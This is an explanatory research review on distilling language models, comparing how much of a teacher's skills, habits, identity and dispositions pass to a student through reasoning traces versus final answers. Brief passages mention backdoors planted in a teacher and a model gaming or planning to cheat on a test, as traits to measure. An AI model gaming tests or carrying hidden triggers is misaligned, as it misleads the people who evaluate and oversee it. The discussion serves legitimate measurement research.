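# How much more of a teacher model's behavior passes through reasoning traces than through final answers

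## Traces, answers and the ways to train a student on them

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. With large language models, a developer usually collects responses that the teacher has written and trains the student to reproduce them. In principle, the developer could also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each word, which hold more information than the words alone. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why text-only distillation dominates. Companies that sell access to a model often keep those probabilities private, and two model families may split text into different pieces, so their probabilities do not correspond.

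Many current models write out their working before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words even when the answer is one line. Training students on traces became common after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, together with six students trained on its output. A developer who has both the trace and the answer can train a student on both or on the answer alone. Either way, the student may pick up not only the teacher's skills but also its ways of working, its name for itself, its attitudes to risky requests, and even a fault that someone planted in the teacher. How much more of this comes through the trace than through the answer depends on what counts as the teacher's behavior, and on details of training and testing that are easy to get wrong.

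### The training text and the loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning further trains a working model, here the student, on pairs of a prompt and a target response. For each token in the target response, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce these losses.

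The same question can yield quite different targets. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, print two solutions to the problem "What is the sum of the positive odd divisors of 60?" Condensed, and with the bare answer added, they give the three training formats:

| Format | Text the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 24 |
| Short trace plus answer | 60 = 2² × 3 × 5. An odd divisor has no factor of 2, so look at 15, whose divisors are 1, 3, 5 and 15. They add up to 24. Answer: 24 |
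| Long trace plus answer | Start with every divisor of 60. There are twelve, from 1, 2, 3 and 4 up to 60. Strike out the even ones. That leaves 1, 3, 5 and 15, with sum 24. Can another route confirm it? Drop the 2s from the factorization and multiply (1 + 3)(1 + 5) = 4 × 6 = 24. Same result. Answer: 24 |

Besides being longer, long traces differ from short ones by including checks, changes of approach and returns to earlier steps. Students copy this style. In the same study, small students trained on long traces wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per response, against 576 for those trained on short traces. Final answers in that study are numbers, but elsewhere they may be letters, programs or several paragraphs of text. An answer of several paragraphs can itself contain a fair amount of reasoning.

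The usual training objective is a plain average over the supervised tokens. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, write it in this form:

L = (1/|T|) · Σ ℓₜ, where ℓₜ = −log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

T is the set of supervised positions, and the sum runs over all of them. If a trace of 4,000 tokens is followed by an answer of 200, the sum has 4,200 terms, each with weight 1/4,200, so the trace supplies about 95% of the total weight and the answer about 5%. If the answer is a single letter, its share falls to one term in 4,001. Traces make up a similar share of real training sets. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) trained students on 635 million tokens with traces and about 25 million without them, so traces were about 96% of the tokens.

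Removing the trace also gives each answer token more weight in the average. In the 4,000/200 example, that weight rises from 1/4,200 to 1/200, a factor of 21. The answer-only student therefore gets no training on the trace and much stronger training on the answer.

Engineers who care mainly about the answer treat the imbalance as a defect. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) warns that long reasoning can outweigh the one token that matters in a safety filter, the label "safe" or "unsafe". In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) add a second round of training that computes loss only on the answer. *Beyond the Answer* mixes in a separately averaged answer loss with weight 0.15, which would raise the answer's share from 5% to 19% in the 4,000/200 example.

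The trace's share of what the student learns need not be 95%, because tokens that the student already predicts with near certainty barely change its parameters, however many there are. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a small group of high-loss tokens provides the main training signal. The most frequent of them mark turns in the reasoning, while routine arithmetic such as "3 + 2 = 5" adds little. The answer may well contribute less than its 5% too, because the student can easily predict it when the trace has just arrived at 24.

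### Five things "teacher behavior" can mean

The most familiar measure is skill, which the experimenter tests by giving the student new questions and counting correct answers. A single benchmark can mislead. In *Beyond the Answer*, training the model Qwen3-8B on bare answers from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, raised its score on new MuSiQue questions from 34.2% to 56.2%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark outside the training data, its score fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on correct traces that the model itself had written gave a lower score than bare answers on MuSiQue (42.6%) but a higher one on 2WikiMultiHopQA (52.1%), so whether traces or answers taught more skill depends on the benchmark.

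Reasoning habits are the way a model works through a problem, such as how often it checks a step, abandons an approach or tries a second one. They show in the student's own traces. The study of small models checked how highly a student would have ranked each token of its fine-tuned output before training. Words like "wait", "But" and "Let" rose the most. *ReJump* (2025) compares the structure of whole traces, and in most of its cases R1's students resembled the teacher more than they resembled their own base models. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) uses base models that can already follow instructions, because otherwise a gain in instruction-following could be mistaken for a reasoning habit.

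A student's stated identity is what it says when asked which model it is or who built it. It is measured by asking the question in many wordings and counting the replies that name the teacher. A few training examples in which the teacher names itself might be enough to produce this trait, so a student that gives the teacher's name need not resemble the teacher in other ways.

Dispositions are broader tendencies that appear across many situations, such as avoiding harm or gaming a test that could be solved honestly. To measure one, an experimenter needs to test the student in many situations unlike the training data and calculate how often the tendency appears. It also helps to train a control student in the same way on outputs from a teacher without the tendency, since fine-tuning on almost anything can change these rates slightly.

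Triggered behavior, or a backdoor, appears only when a particular phrase or kind of request is present. Measuring it requires the rate of the behavior both with and without the trigger. A benchmark that never contains the trigger won't detect it.

For each of the five, the quantity of interest is a difference. Let M be the accuracy, similarity or rate in question:

extra transfer = M(student trained on traces and answers) − M(student trained on answers)

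*Beyond the Answer* defines this for benchmark scores, but the definition could apply to other measures too. An experiment without the second term can show that a trait passed from teacher to student, but not how much of the trait would have passed without the trace. Few studies of dispositions include the second term.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two students should see the same questions, but developers usually throw away traces that end in a wrong answer, which removes a disproportionate number of hard questions. In the MuSiQue result above, the answer-only student trained on 4,000 questions, while the student trained on its own traces had only the 1,466 it had answered correctly. Both runs took 500 steps of 16 examples, so the answer-only student went through its data twice and the other student more than five times. These differences could explain part of the gap. Li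 and colleagues therefore present the scores as a comparison of complete recipes, and define a stricter control with identical questions, answers, starting point and sampling schedule. When the small-model study compared long with short traces, it avoided the problem by keeping only questions that both of its teachers had solved.

The answers should match as well. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) used a single teacher on identical prompts and switched its reasoning mode on or off, which rules out differences between teachers. But the teacher wrote a new response in each mode, so the answers can differ in wording and quality, and a response written with reasoning off may still explain its steps. Griot and colleagues isolated the trace more cleanly by deleting it and leaving the answer unchanged.

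No choice of how much to train each student is neutral. With 10,000 questions, each with a 4,000-token trace and a 200-token answer, the trace student trains on 42 million tokens and the answer student on 2 million. Matching the tokens requires either 21 passes over the same answers, which encourages memorization, or 21 times as many questions, which breaks the first condition. Matching the training steps leaves the answer student with far less text. This choice can reverse a result. Boizard and colleagues found that traces usually won between students of equal size, but that at equal training compute, a larger student trained without traces was generally the better choice. To study what passes from a teacher, it seems natural to start with equal examples and equal steps, and to use a token-matched run as a check.

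### A student trained on answers may simply reason less

The last condition, which causes the most trouble, is that both students are equally allowed to reason at test time. Suppose a student trained on traces scores 20 points higher in mathematics than one trained on answers. The traces may have improved its mathematical ability. Or the two students may be about equally able, but each reproduces the format of its training text, so one works through the problem in writing while the other gives only a number.

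In *Scale or Reason?*, students trained on traces wrote 7 to 15 times as much as their counterparts of the same size. In one pair of runs by Griot and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3,528 tokens per response after training on traces and 2 tokens after training on answers. Its mathematics accuracy was 45.8% after training on traces and 13.1% after training on answers, a gap of 33 points. The gap was 10 points in science, where recall helps more. Writing too few tokens to work through a problem would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in what the students learned.

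Switching the student's reasoning mode back on does not reliably fix this. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on direct answers no longer used the mode when it was available. In *OraclePhys* (2026), such a model did start to reason, but every response hit the length limit before the trace ended. Further training on 4,000 short chains of reasoning restored the ability but lowered accuracy with reasoning off by 7 points, so the repair also changed the student being studied. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes the general pattern and notes that it mostly doesn't show up in scores on final answers.

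Telling both students not to reason is also difficult, because models often don't follow the instruction. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models told not to think, annotators found text before the answer in 402 of 600 outputs.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, placed the explanation after the answer in the training text, so that the student answers before it writes any reasoning. Small students trained this way still outperformed those trained only on answers, and the gain must have come from training because no reasoning preceded the answer at test time. For long traces, the most informative approach is probably to test both students with and without reasoning and report how much each one wrote.

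The same confound could affect dispositions. A student that writes 2,000 tokens before acting can form a plan to cheat, or reason its way out of one, which a student that acts at once cannot do. This is an inference from the results on skill, but it is enough reason to check trace lengths before attributing a difference in behavior to the training data.

### Three experiments that look alike

Discussions of traces and answers often run together three experiments with different logic.

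| Design | What varies | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the trace | One student trains on traces and answers, the other on the same answers alone | How much the trace adds to the answer |
| Changing the trace under fixed answers | Both students train on traces, from different sources or with different content, and the answers stay the same | That something in the trace affects the student |
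| Changing the text under examination | Nothing in training. An examiner reads a finished student's traces, or its answers | Where a trait is visible |

Only removing the trace measures the difference defined earlier. Changing the trace while keeping the answers fixed is still informative, because identical answers cannot explain why two students diverge. In *TraceForge* (2026), for example, two students trained on the same questions and answers scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher with traces rewritten in a style familiar to them than with the teacher's own traces. But neither student was trained on answers alone, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done without traces.

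People most often misread the design that compares a single student's traces with its answers. Suppose a classifier can identify the student's teacher from the traces but not from the answers. This shows that the teacher's mark is easier to detect in the student's traces, perhaps only because they are longer. It does not show whether the traces or the answers in the training text left the mark, because the student was trained only once and the same training shaped both kinds of output.

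Some papers, including *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), use "answer-only" for training that keeps the trace in the text but computes no loss on it, which is different from removing the trace. The student learns to predict the answer from the question and a supplied trace, but at test time it has to write the trace itself, which it has not practiced. When Shi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, it followed the required layout of trace and answer on 59% of grade-school math problems, compared with 99.8% when the loss covered the whole response.

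## Rationale distillation before reasoning models, 2022 to 2024

Researchers compared worked solutions with final answers as training data well before models wrote reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. In 2022, worked solutions were usually a few sentences long, and papers called them rationales. The student models were far weaker than current ones, and some could barely solve school arithmetic problems. These studies are still useful because several of them trained a second student on answers alone, which many later studies did not.

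### The first students trained on worked solutions

By 2022 it was clear that prompting models to reason step by step helped very large models but not small ones. Two groups tried training small models on the reasoning of large ones instead. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) gave a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 questions followed by "Let's think step by step" and discarded responses with wrong final answers. They fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on the remaining rationales and answers. They also fine-tuned the largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters, on questions and correct answers alone.

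At that size, the student trained on rationales did better on seven of twelve benchmarks. It scored 60% against 14% on questions about dates, and 33% against 15% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. It did worse on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where it scored 57% against 76%. It also did worse on StrategyQA, another commonsense benchmark, and on three sets of fairly simple arithmetic problems. A student that writes out its reasoning has more chances to make a mistake before it answers, and Ho and colleagues attributed a large portion of the arithmetic errors to miscalculation.

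Some of these losses disappeared when the teacher wrote many different rationales for each question. With 64 rationales per question, the student's score on SVAMP, one of the simple arithmetic datasets, rose from 13% to 30%, above the 21% scored by the student trained only on answers. Answer-only data can't be expanded in the same way, because there are many ways to explain a correct answer but usually only one way to state it. The extra rationales also gave the student trained on them far more text, so the two students no longer had equal amounts of training.

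Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM to teach T5, an older and smaller Google model. The largest student, with 11 billion parameters, solved 8.1% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K after training on answers and 22.0% after training on PaLM's rationales, even though filtering had removed about a fifth of the questions from the rationale training set. The rationale-trained student's score rose to 38.2% when a program redid the arithmetic in its output, which shows that it had often learned to set up a problem but couldn't do the sums.

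Magister and colleagues describe a gain on StrategyQA from 68.1% to 72.0%, but in their full results the 72.0% comes from a student trained on the dataset's own reasoning steps. The student trained on PaLM's rationales scored 67.2% and the one trained on GPT-3's scored 63.8%, both below the 68.1% of the student trained on answers alone. Neither of these first two studies found that a teacher's rationales beat answers alone on commonsense questions.

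Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B with and without rationales on 18 tasks. Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of them but raised it by more than 40% on all four mathematics benchmarks. Rationales tended to help more on harder tasks. The researchers measured difficulty partly by how poorly the model did when trained on answers alone.

The early gains in mathematics have been harder to reproduce at the same size with current students, because these models can already work through problems in writing, whereas T5 had to be trained to do so. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters usually scored lower on mathematics after training on a teacher's rationales than before distillation. The paper suggests that the new training overwrote some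 of what they already knew. Distillation still helped on most of 15 other reasoning tasks, which the researchers had picked because teachers far outscored students on them. The paper did not compare these students with any trained on answers alone.

Later work also raises doubts about how Magister and colleagues obtained their rationales. They showed PaLM the correct answer before it wrote the explanation, which raised the share of GSM8K problems with a usable rationale from 60% to 79%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested a similar method on Qwen3-8B. The model wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, either without seeing the answer or with the answer shown and an instruction to arrive at it. All the traces kept for training were correct. The model scored 95.1% on the MATH-500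 benchmark after training on the traces it wrote without the answer, and 78.9% after training on those it wrote with the answer and the instruction. Most of the drop came from the instruction, since the model scored 93.7% or 94.3% when the answer was still shown but the wording was more neutral.

The evidence is not enough to conclude that PaLM's rationales were harmful, because a student that starts at 8% can fall much less than one that starts at 95%, and the prompts differed. But Magister and colleagues did not report a student trained on rationales written without the answer, so their results don't show whether the extra rationales were as good as the others.

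### Distilling Step-by-Step: the rationale as a separate task

A student that learns to write a rationale and then an answer must write the rationale every time someone uses it. This takes computing time, and a mistake in the rationale can make the answer wrong. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the student to produce the answer, which they call the label, and the rationale as two separate tasks, so that in use it could answer without writing a rationale.

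One of their examples asks how much more carpet Jesse needs for a room 11 feet by 15 feet if she already has 16 square feet. The label is (11 × 15) − 16. The rationale explains that area is length times width and applies this to the room. The student sees the question with one of two prefixes. After the first prefix it learns to write only the label, and after the second only the rationale. The loss adds the two tasks together:

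L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L_label = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L_rationale = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), rᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, f is the student, and xᵢ, yᵢ and rᵢ are a question, its label and its rationale. ℓ is the same −log p loss as before, applied to the tokens of the target. The experimenter chooses λ, the weight of the rationale task, and setting it to zero gives answer-only training. Because the label has its own term, a long rationale does not reduce the label's weight in the loss.

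Ordinary rationale distillation trains the student to predict a label from a question and a rationale, which is of little use until the student has written the rationale. Hsieh and colleagues' method trains the student to predict the label from the question alone, so it needs no rationale at test time. The rationale can affect the label only through the parameters shared by the two tasks, predicting labels and generating rationales. Presumably, learning to produce "area is length times width" from a question about carpet leads the student to represent the question in a way that also helps it predict the label.

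This design is well suited to comparing traces with answers because both students write only a label when tested, so neither can gain accuracy by writing more. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of T5 students with 220 million parameters, trained on all the available examples with PaLM's rationales. The first two benchmarks test whether the student can tell if one statement follows from another.

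| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale, then label, in one sequence | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Labels and rationales as separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training the student to produce the rationale and the label as separate tasks improved results by six points on ANLI and by one to three points elsewhere. Putting both in one sequence made little difference, and on two benchmarks it did slightly worse than leaving the rationale out.

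The savings in data look larger. When trained on rationales as a separate task, the small student beat the label-only student trained on the full dataset with 12.5% of the examples on e-SNLI, 25% on ANLI, 75% on CommonsenseQA and 80% on SVAMP. On e-SNLI, though, it was already above the label-only student's 88.38% with an eighth of the data and reached only 89.51% with all of it. The last seven-eighths of the examples added about one point at most, so an eightfold saving in examples can go with a very small difference in skill.

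Students trained this way also outscored their teacher. On ANLI, a student with 770 million parameters beat PaLM using 80% of the training examples, while a student of the same size trained only on labels could not match PaLM even with all of them. But the student had trained on the task, and PaLM had seen only a handful of examples in its prompt, so the result concerns one narrow skill.

Hsieh and colleagues repeated the training with rationales from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, in place of PaLM's. The student gained 4.6 points on ANLI, compared with 6.0 with PaLM's rationales, but only 0.4 on SVAMP, compared with 2.9. Most of the benefit on ANLI seems to come from having any reasonable explanation, while the arithmetic benefit on SVAMP depended much more on which model wrote the explanation.

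Classifiers, where speed matters, can still be trained on rationales without generating them at test time. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) does this, using a teacher that justifies the correct label in a few sentences without restating it. For mathematics, later results suggest that a student does much worse when it doesn't write out its work. Zhu and colleagues found gains of more than 40% on four benchmarks, including SVAMP, with a student that reasons before it answers. Hsieh and colleagues' student, which answers at once, went from 62.6% to 65.5% on SVAMP. The models and training sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of what rationales add in arithmetic comes from working through the problem at test time.

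### Imitating ChatGPT, and Orca's explanations

By 2023 developers had also begun to distill general-purpose assistants by training open models to imitate ChatGPT's replies to all sorts of requests. The replies had no separate reasoning trace, and the final answer was often several paragraphs long. Early reports claimed that these models came close to ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' replies as at least equal to ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the trained models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions,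 a set of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The students had picked up style. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% of cases in which a second reply from ChatGPT matched its first. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Style seems to pass easily in other settings too. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that small students keep some of the sentence patterns their teachers use often.

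In a second experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions with answers of only a few words, then trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on them. Its accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 27%. Training on this small set of very short answers improved the tested skill more than training on a far larger set of long replies. Some of the gain may come from format, because the benchmark requires an exact match, which a chatty answer can miss. Even so, the result is evidence against any simple rule that more teacher text transfers more skill.

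The imitators also became less toxic because they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. So some of ChatGPT's safety behavior passed through final answers alone, at least on the one benchmark used to measure it.

*Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft, gave a different explanation for why imitators failed. It argued that plain replies are too shallow to learn from, and that students copy their style without the reasoning behind them. The researchers paired tasks from FLAN, a large public collection of instructions, with 16 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's request. Some asked the teacher to think step by step and justify its answer, and another asked for an explanation that a five-year-old could follow. The researchers collected about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, and trained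 a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the ChatGPT responses first, then on the GPT-4 responses. They called the method explanation tuning.

Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Vicuna, an imitator of the same size, had trained on roughly 70,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This comparison, the one usually cited as evidence for explanations over plain responses, does not isolate the effect of explanations, because Orca also had many times more data, a stronger second teacher, and training tasks much closer to those on the benchmark. Gudibande and colleagues showed with 6,000 short answers that relevant data can raise a score without explanations. A fair test would have trained another student on the same FLAN tasks with GPT-4's plain answers.

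Orca and the *False Promise* study therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Broad imitation with a modest amount of data mostly transfers style, while training on a large set of relevant tasks improves performance on similar ones. Neither study isolates how much the explanations contribute.

More recent evidence shows that a student can learn to sound like an expert while its stated reasoning gets worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's step-by-step solutions to medical exam questions. Training raised the student's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4%, measured by its majority answer over 64 attempts. But the share of its written steps that another model judged false also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. A clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the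 same ordering. On most of the questions the student newly got right, the correct option had been its second choice before training. The reasoning of the much weaker Mistral-7B instead improved with training.

### Shuffled rationales and fifteen key words

If a student's answers can improve while its reasoning gets worse, the reasoning may not be what helps. Wadhwa and colleagues, whose students still gained from rationales placed after the answer, tested this in 2024 by damaging the rationales in various ways. Their teacher, Mistral-7B, wrote explanations averaging 36 tokens for three sets of multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and elementary science. The table shows the percent accuracy of GPT-2, the smallest student.

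| Text added to the answer in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.20 | 69.71 | 66.27 |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Shuffled rationale before the answer | 34.56 | 41.64 | 32.88 |
| Shuffled rationale after the answer | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |
| 15 key tokens after the answer | 71.30 | 74.86 | 71.26 |
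| 15 words similar to the answer | 63.81 | 60.02 | 59.90 |

Shuffling the words of a rationale ruined its benefit when the rationale came before the answer, but did almost no harm when it came after. A student that writes the rationale first has to produce scrambled words at test time and base its answer on them, whereas the scrambling affects a student that answers first only through training. Two larger students, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, showed the same pattern.

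To find the key tokens, the researchers took a student that reasons before answering, estimated how much each token of the rationale contributed to its answer, and kept the 15 that contributed most. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". The selected tokens worked about as well as full rationales, even when shuffled. Words that only resembled the answer gave almost no benefit. Meaningless filler tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 somewhat, perhaps by giving it more computation, but never as much as real rationales.

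So on these questions a rationale helps mainly by supplying words that connect the question to the answer. A student that trains on "bodybuilder", "strength" and "throw" together can learn how they are connected without following an argument. A finding about date questions also fits this explanation. Ho and colleagues found a reasoning error in 27.6% of the teacher's responses that reached the correct answer, and their tests suggested that such responses could still help the student.

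The comparison between rationales placed before and after the answer does not cleanly separate students that reason first from students that answer first. One example rationale printed by Wadhwa and colleagues opens with "The answer is B because". A student that learns to write this before its final answer still states its choice before giving reasons for it. If many of the rationales have this form, the experiment provides little evidence about students that work toward an answer.

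The early studies also disagree about the effect of training students to give rationales before the answer, even on a single benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, this training lowered the score of Ho and colleagues' largest student by 19 points and that of Hsieh and colleagues' student by about one, while Wadhwa and colleagues' three students gained between two and four. Filtering may explain part of the difference. Ho and colleagues discarded their teacher's wrong responses, which probably removed over a third of the training questions, since the teacher answered only 62% of the test questions correctly. Wadhwa and colleagues gave their teacher the correct answer, so they could use every question.

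The larger limitation is the kind of question tested. Choosing between a nerd and a bodybuilder takes a single association, which remains even when the words of the rationale are shuffled. In "5 + 6 = 11, and 11 × 2 = 22", most of the content depends on the order. Lee and colleagues found a similar divide in 2026. Traces written toward a known answer lowered a student model's score by 16 points on competition mathematics but did not lower it on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science. Later experiments altered long traces to test directly how much order and correctness matter when a trace contains real working.

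Fifteen words in random order improved GPT-2's accuracy as much as the full explanation did, but they cannot teach a student how its teacher checks a step or decides to abandon an approach. For short rationales, then, a student's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned to reason as its teacher does.

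## Students trained on full, shortened and missing traces

Much of a long reasoning trace consists of checks, restatements and abandoned attempts. Removing these should do little harm if a student model learns mainly from the steps that lead to the answer, but should make the student worse if it also learns from the rest of the trace. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this by compressing traces, cutting them off partway or deleting them altogether.

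### Two teachers and 48 students

*Compress-Distill* is the largest of these comparisons. Griot and colleagues gave two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, questions in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday knowledge. They kept about 283,000 responses with correct answers from Qwen and 282,000 from gpt-oss. Roughly 90% of the Qwen teacher's responses came from two multiple-choice datasets, one of medical exam questions and one of algebra word problems, so the final answer is usually a single letter.

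Two other models then rewrote every trace, with instructions to shorten it but keep the essential steps, key insights and final answer. Llama-3.3-70B reduced the Qwen teacher's traces to 14% of their original length on average, and Ministral-3-14B reduced them to 9%. The traces from gpt-oss-120B, which were originally about half as long as Qwen's, shrank to 21% and 15%. A judge model compared the compressed Qwen traces with the originals and rated 98% of them faithful, so rewriting errors probably explain little of the results that follow.

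The students were Qwen3.5 base models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B. Griot and colleagues trained the three smaller ones with both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. They trained gpt-oss-20B only with full fine-tuning. They ran each of these seven combinations of student and method on raw traces and both compressed versions from each of the two teachers, for 42 runs. Six answer-only runs bring the total to 48.

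The researchers did seven extra runs to check whether compression does more than save tokens. They cut each raw Qwen trace to the same number of tokens as Ministral's compressed version and left the final answer in place. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, for students of the Qwen teacher.

| Student and method | Raw trace | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Cut off | Answer only |
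|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, full | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 | — |

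Raw traces gave the highest overall accuracy in every row, and also for students of gpt-oss-120B. Students also copied the length of their training traces. With LoRA, the 9-billion-parameter student averaged 1,827 tokens per response after training on raw traces, 223 after Llama's compressed traces and 168 after Ministral's. Cut-off traces had the same number of tokens as Ministral's, but the student trained on them averaged 483 tokens per response.

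The answer-only results under full fine-tuning mostly reflect failed training. Both Qwen students hit the 8,192-token limit on 99.9% of the questions because they did not learn to stop. Llama stopped after two tokens but scored below chance on most multiple-choice questions. Griot and colleagues suggest that base models may need a different training setup to learn to answer directly. These three scores are therefore weak evidence of how much of a teacher's skill its answers can pass on, and the LoRA runs are the fairer comparison.

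### Close on science, far behind in mathematics

Training on answers alone came closest to training on raw traces when the 9-billion-parameter student was trained with LoRA, scoring 78.1% against 86.2%. The gap varied widely by subject. It was 3.4 points in science (91.1% against 94.5%), 5 points in everyday knowledge, 10 points in medicine and 62 points in mathematics (31.9% against 94.3%). The mathematics gap had little effect on the average because mathematics made up only a small part of the test.

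Griot and colleagues did not report how the students scored before training, but a recent 9-billion-parameter base model has presumably already learned a good deal of school mathematics. If so, much of this gap may again reflect how much the two students wrote before answering rather than a difference in their knowledge of mathematics.

The compressed traces support this reading. After training on Llama's compressed versions, the same student scored 90.4% in mathematics. This closed 94% of the gap between training on answers and training on raw traces, with responses about an eighth as long. Most of the benefit came from having a worked solution at all, and the remaining seven-eighths of the text added four points.

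In medicine, the compressed traces closed only about 60% of the gap. Griot and colleagues think this is because medical traces are dense with facts, such as drug names and doses, so each omission does more harm than it would in a wordy derivation. If they are right, long medical traces pass on some of the teacher's knowledge that short ones leave out.

Which part of the trace remains also matters. In mathematics, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 61.2% when trained on cut-off traces and 88.9% when trained on Ministral's compressed ones, although both had the same token budget. Ministral's compressed traces normally still reach the answer, while a trace cut to about a tenth of its length usually stops long before that, so the answer follows without the steps that lead to it.

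### Why a cut-off trace can be worse than none

The clearest case of harm from cut-off traces comes from web agents, which are models that operate websites. At every step an agent chooses a short action, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, which takes the place of a final answer. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 successful runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro on six websites, including a forum, a shop and a map service. At each of 16,353 steps, the student saw the page and learned to write the teacher's reasoning, averaging about 1,000 characters, and then the action.

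Lù and Reddy repeated the training with the reasoning shortened or removed. They tested every student on 381 new tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same websites.

| Reasoning in the training text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 31.0% |
| Full reasoning | 41.5% |
| No reasoning, actions only | 33.6% |
| Reasoning cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Reasoning cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |

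Training with full reasoning raised the success rate by 10.5 points, and training on actions alone raised it by 2.6, so the traces accounted for 7.9 points of extra transfer. Extra demonstrations did not make up for missing reasoning. A student trained on 715 runs with reasoning completed 37.0% of the tasks, more than the student trained on the actions from all 2,322 runs.

Both students trained on cut-off reasoning did worse than the one trained on none. Lù and Reddy attribute this to the student learning to produce reasoning that stops in mid-thought. Suppose the teacher describes a page of orders, notices that two are pending, compares their dates and clicks on the newer one. With the second half of the reasoning removed, the training text goes from the description to the click without the comparison that justified it. The student learns that a partial description is enough to act on,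 so in use it will write a similar fragment and choose without comparing anything, a habit that a student trained on actions alone does not pick up.

This explanation fits the results, but Lù and Reddy did not test it separately, and some of the differences are small. The 2.6-point difference between no reasoning and the 500-character version is about ten tasks and could be due to chance. The drop to 26.8% is less likely to be due to chance.

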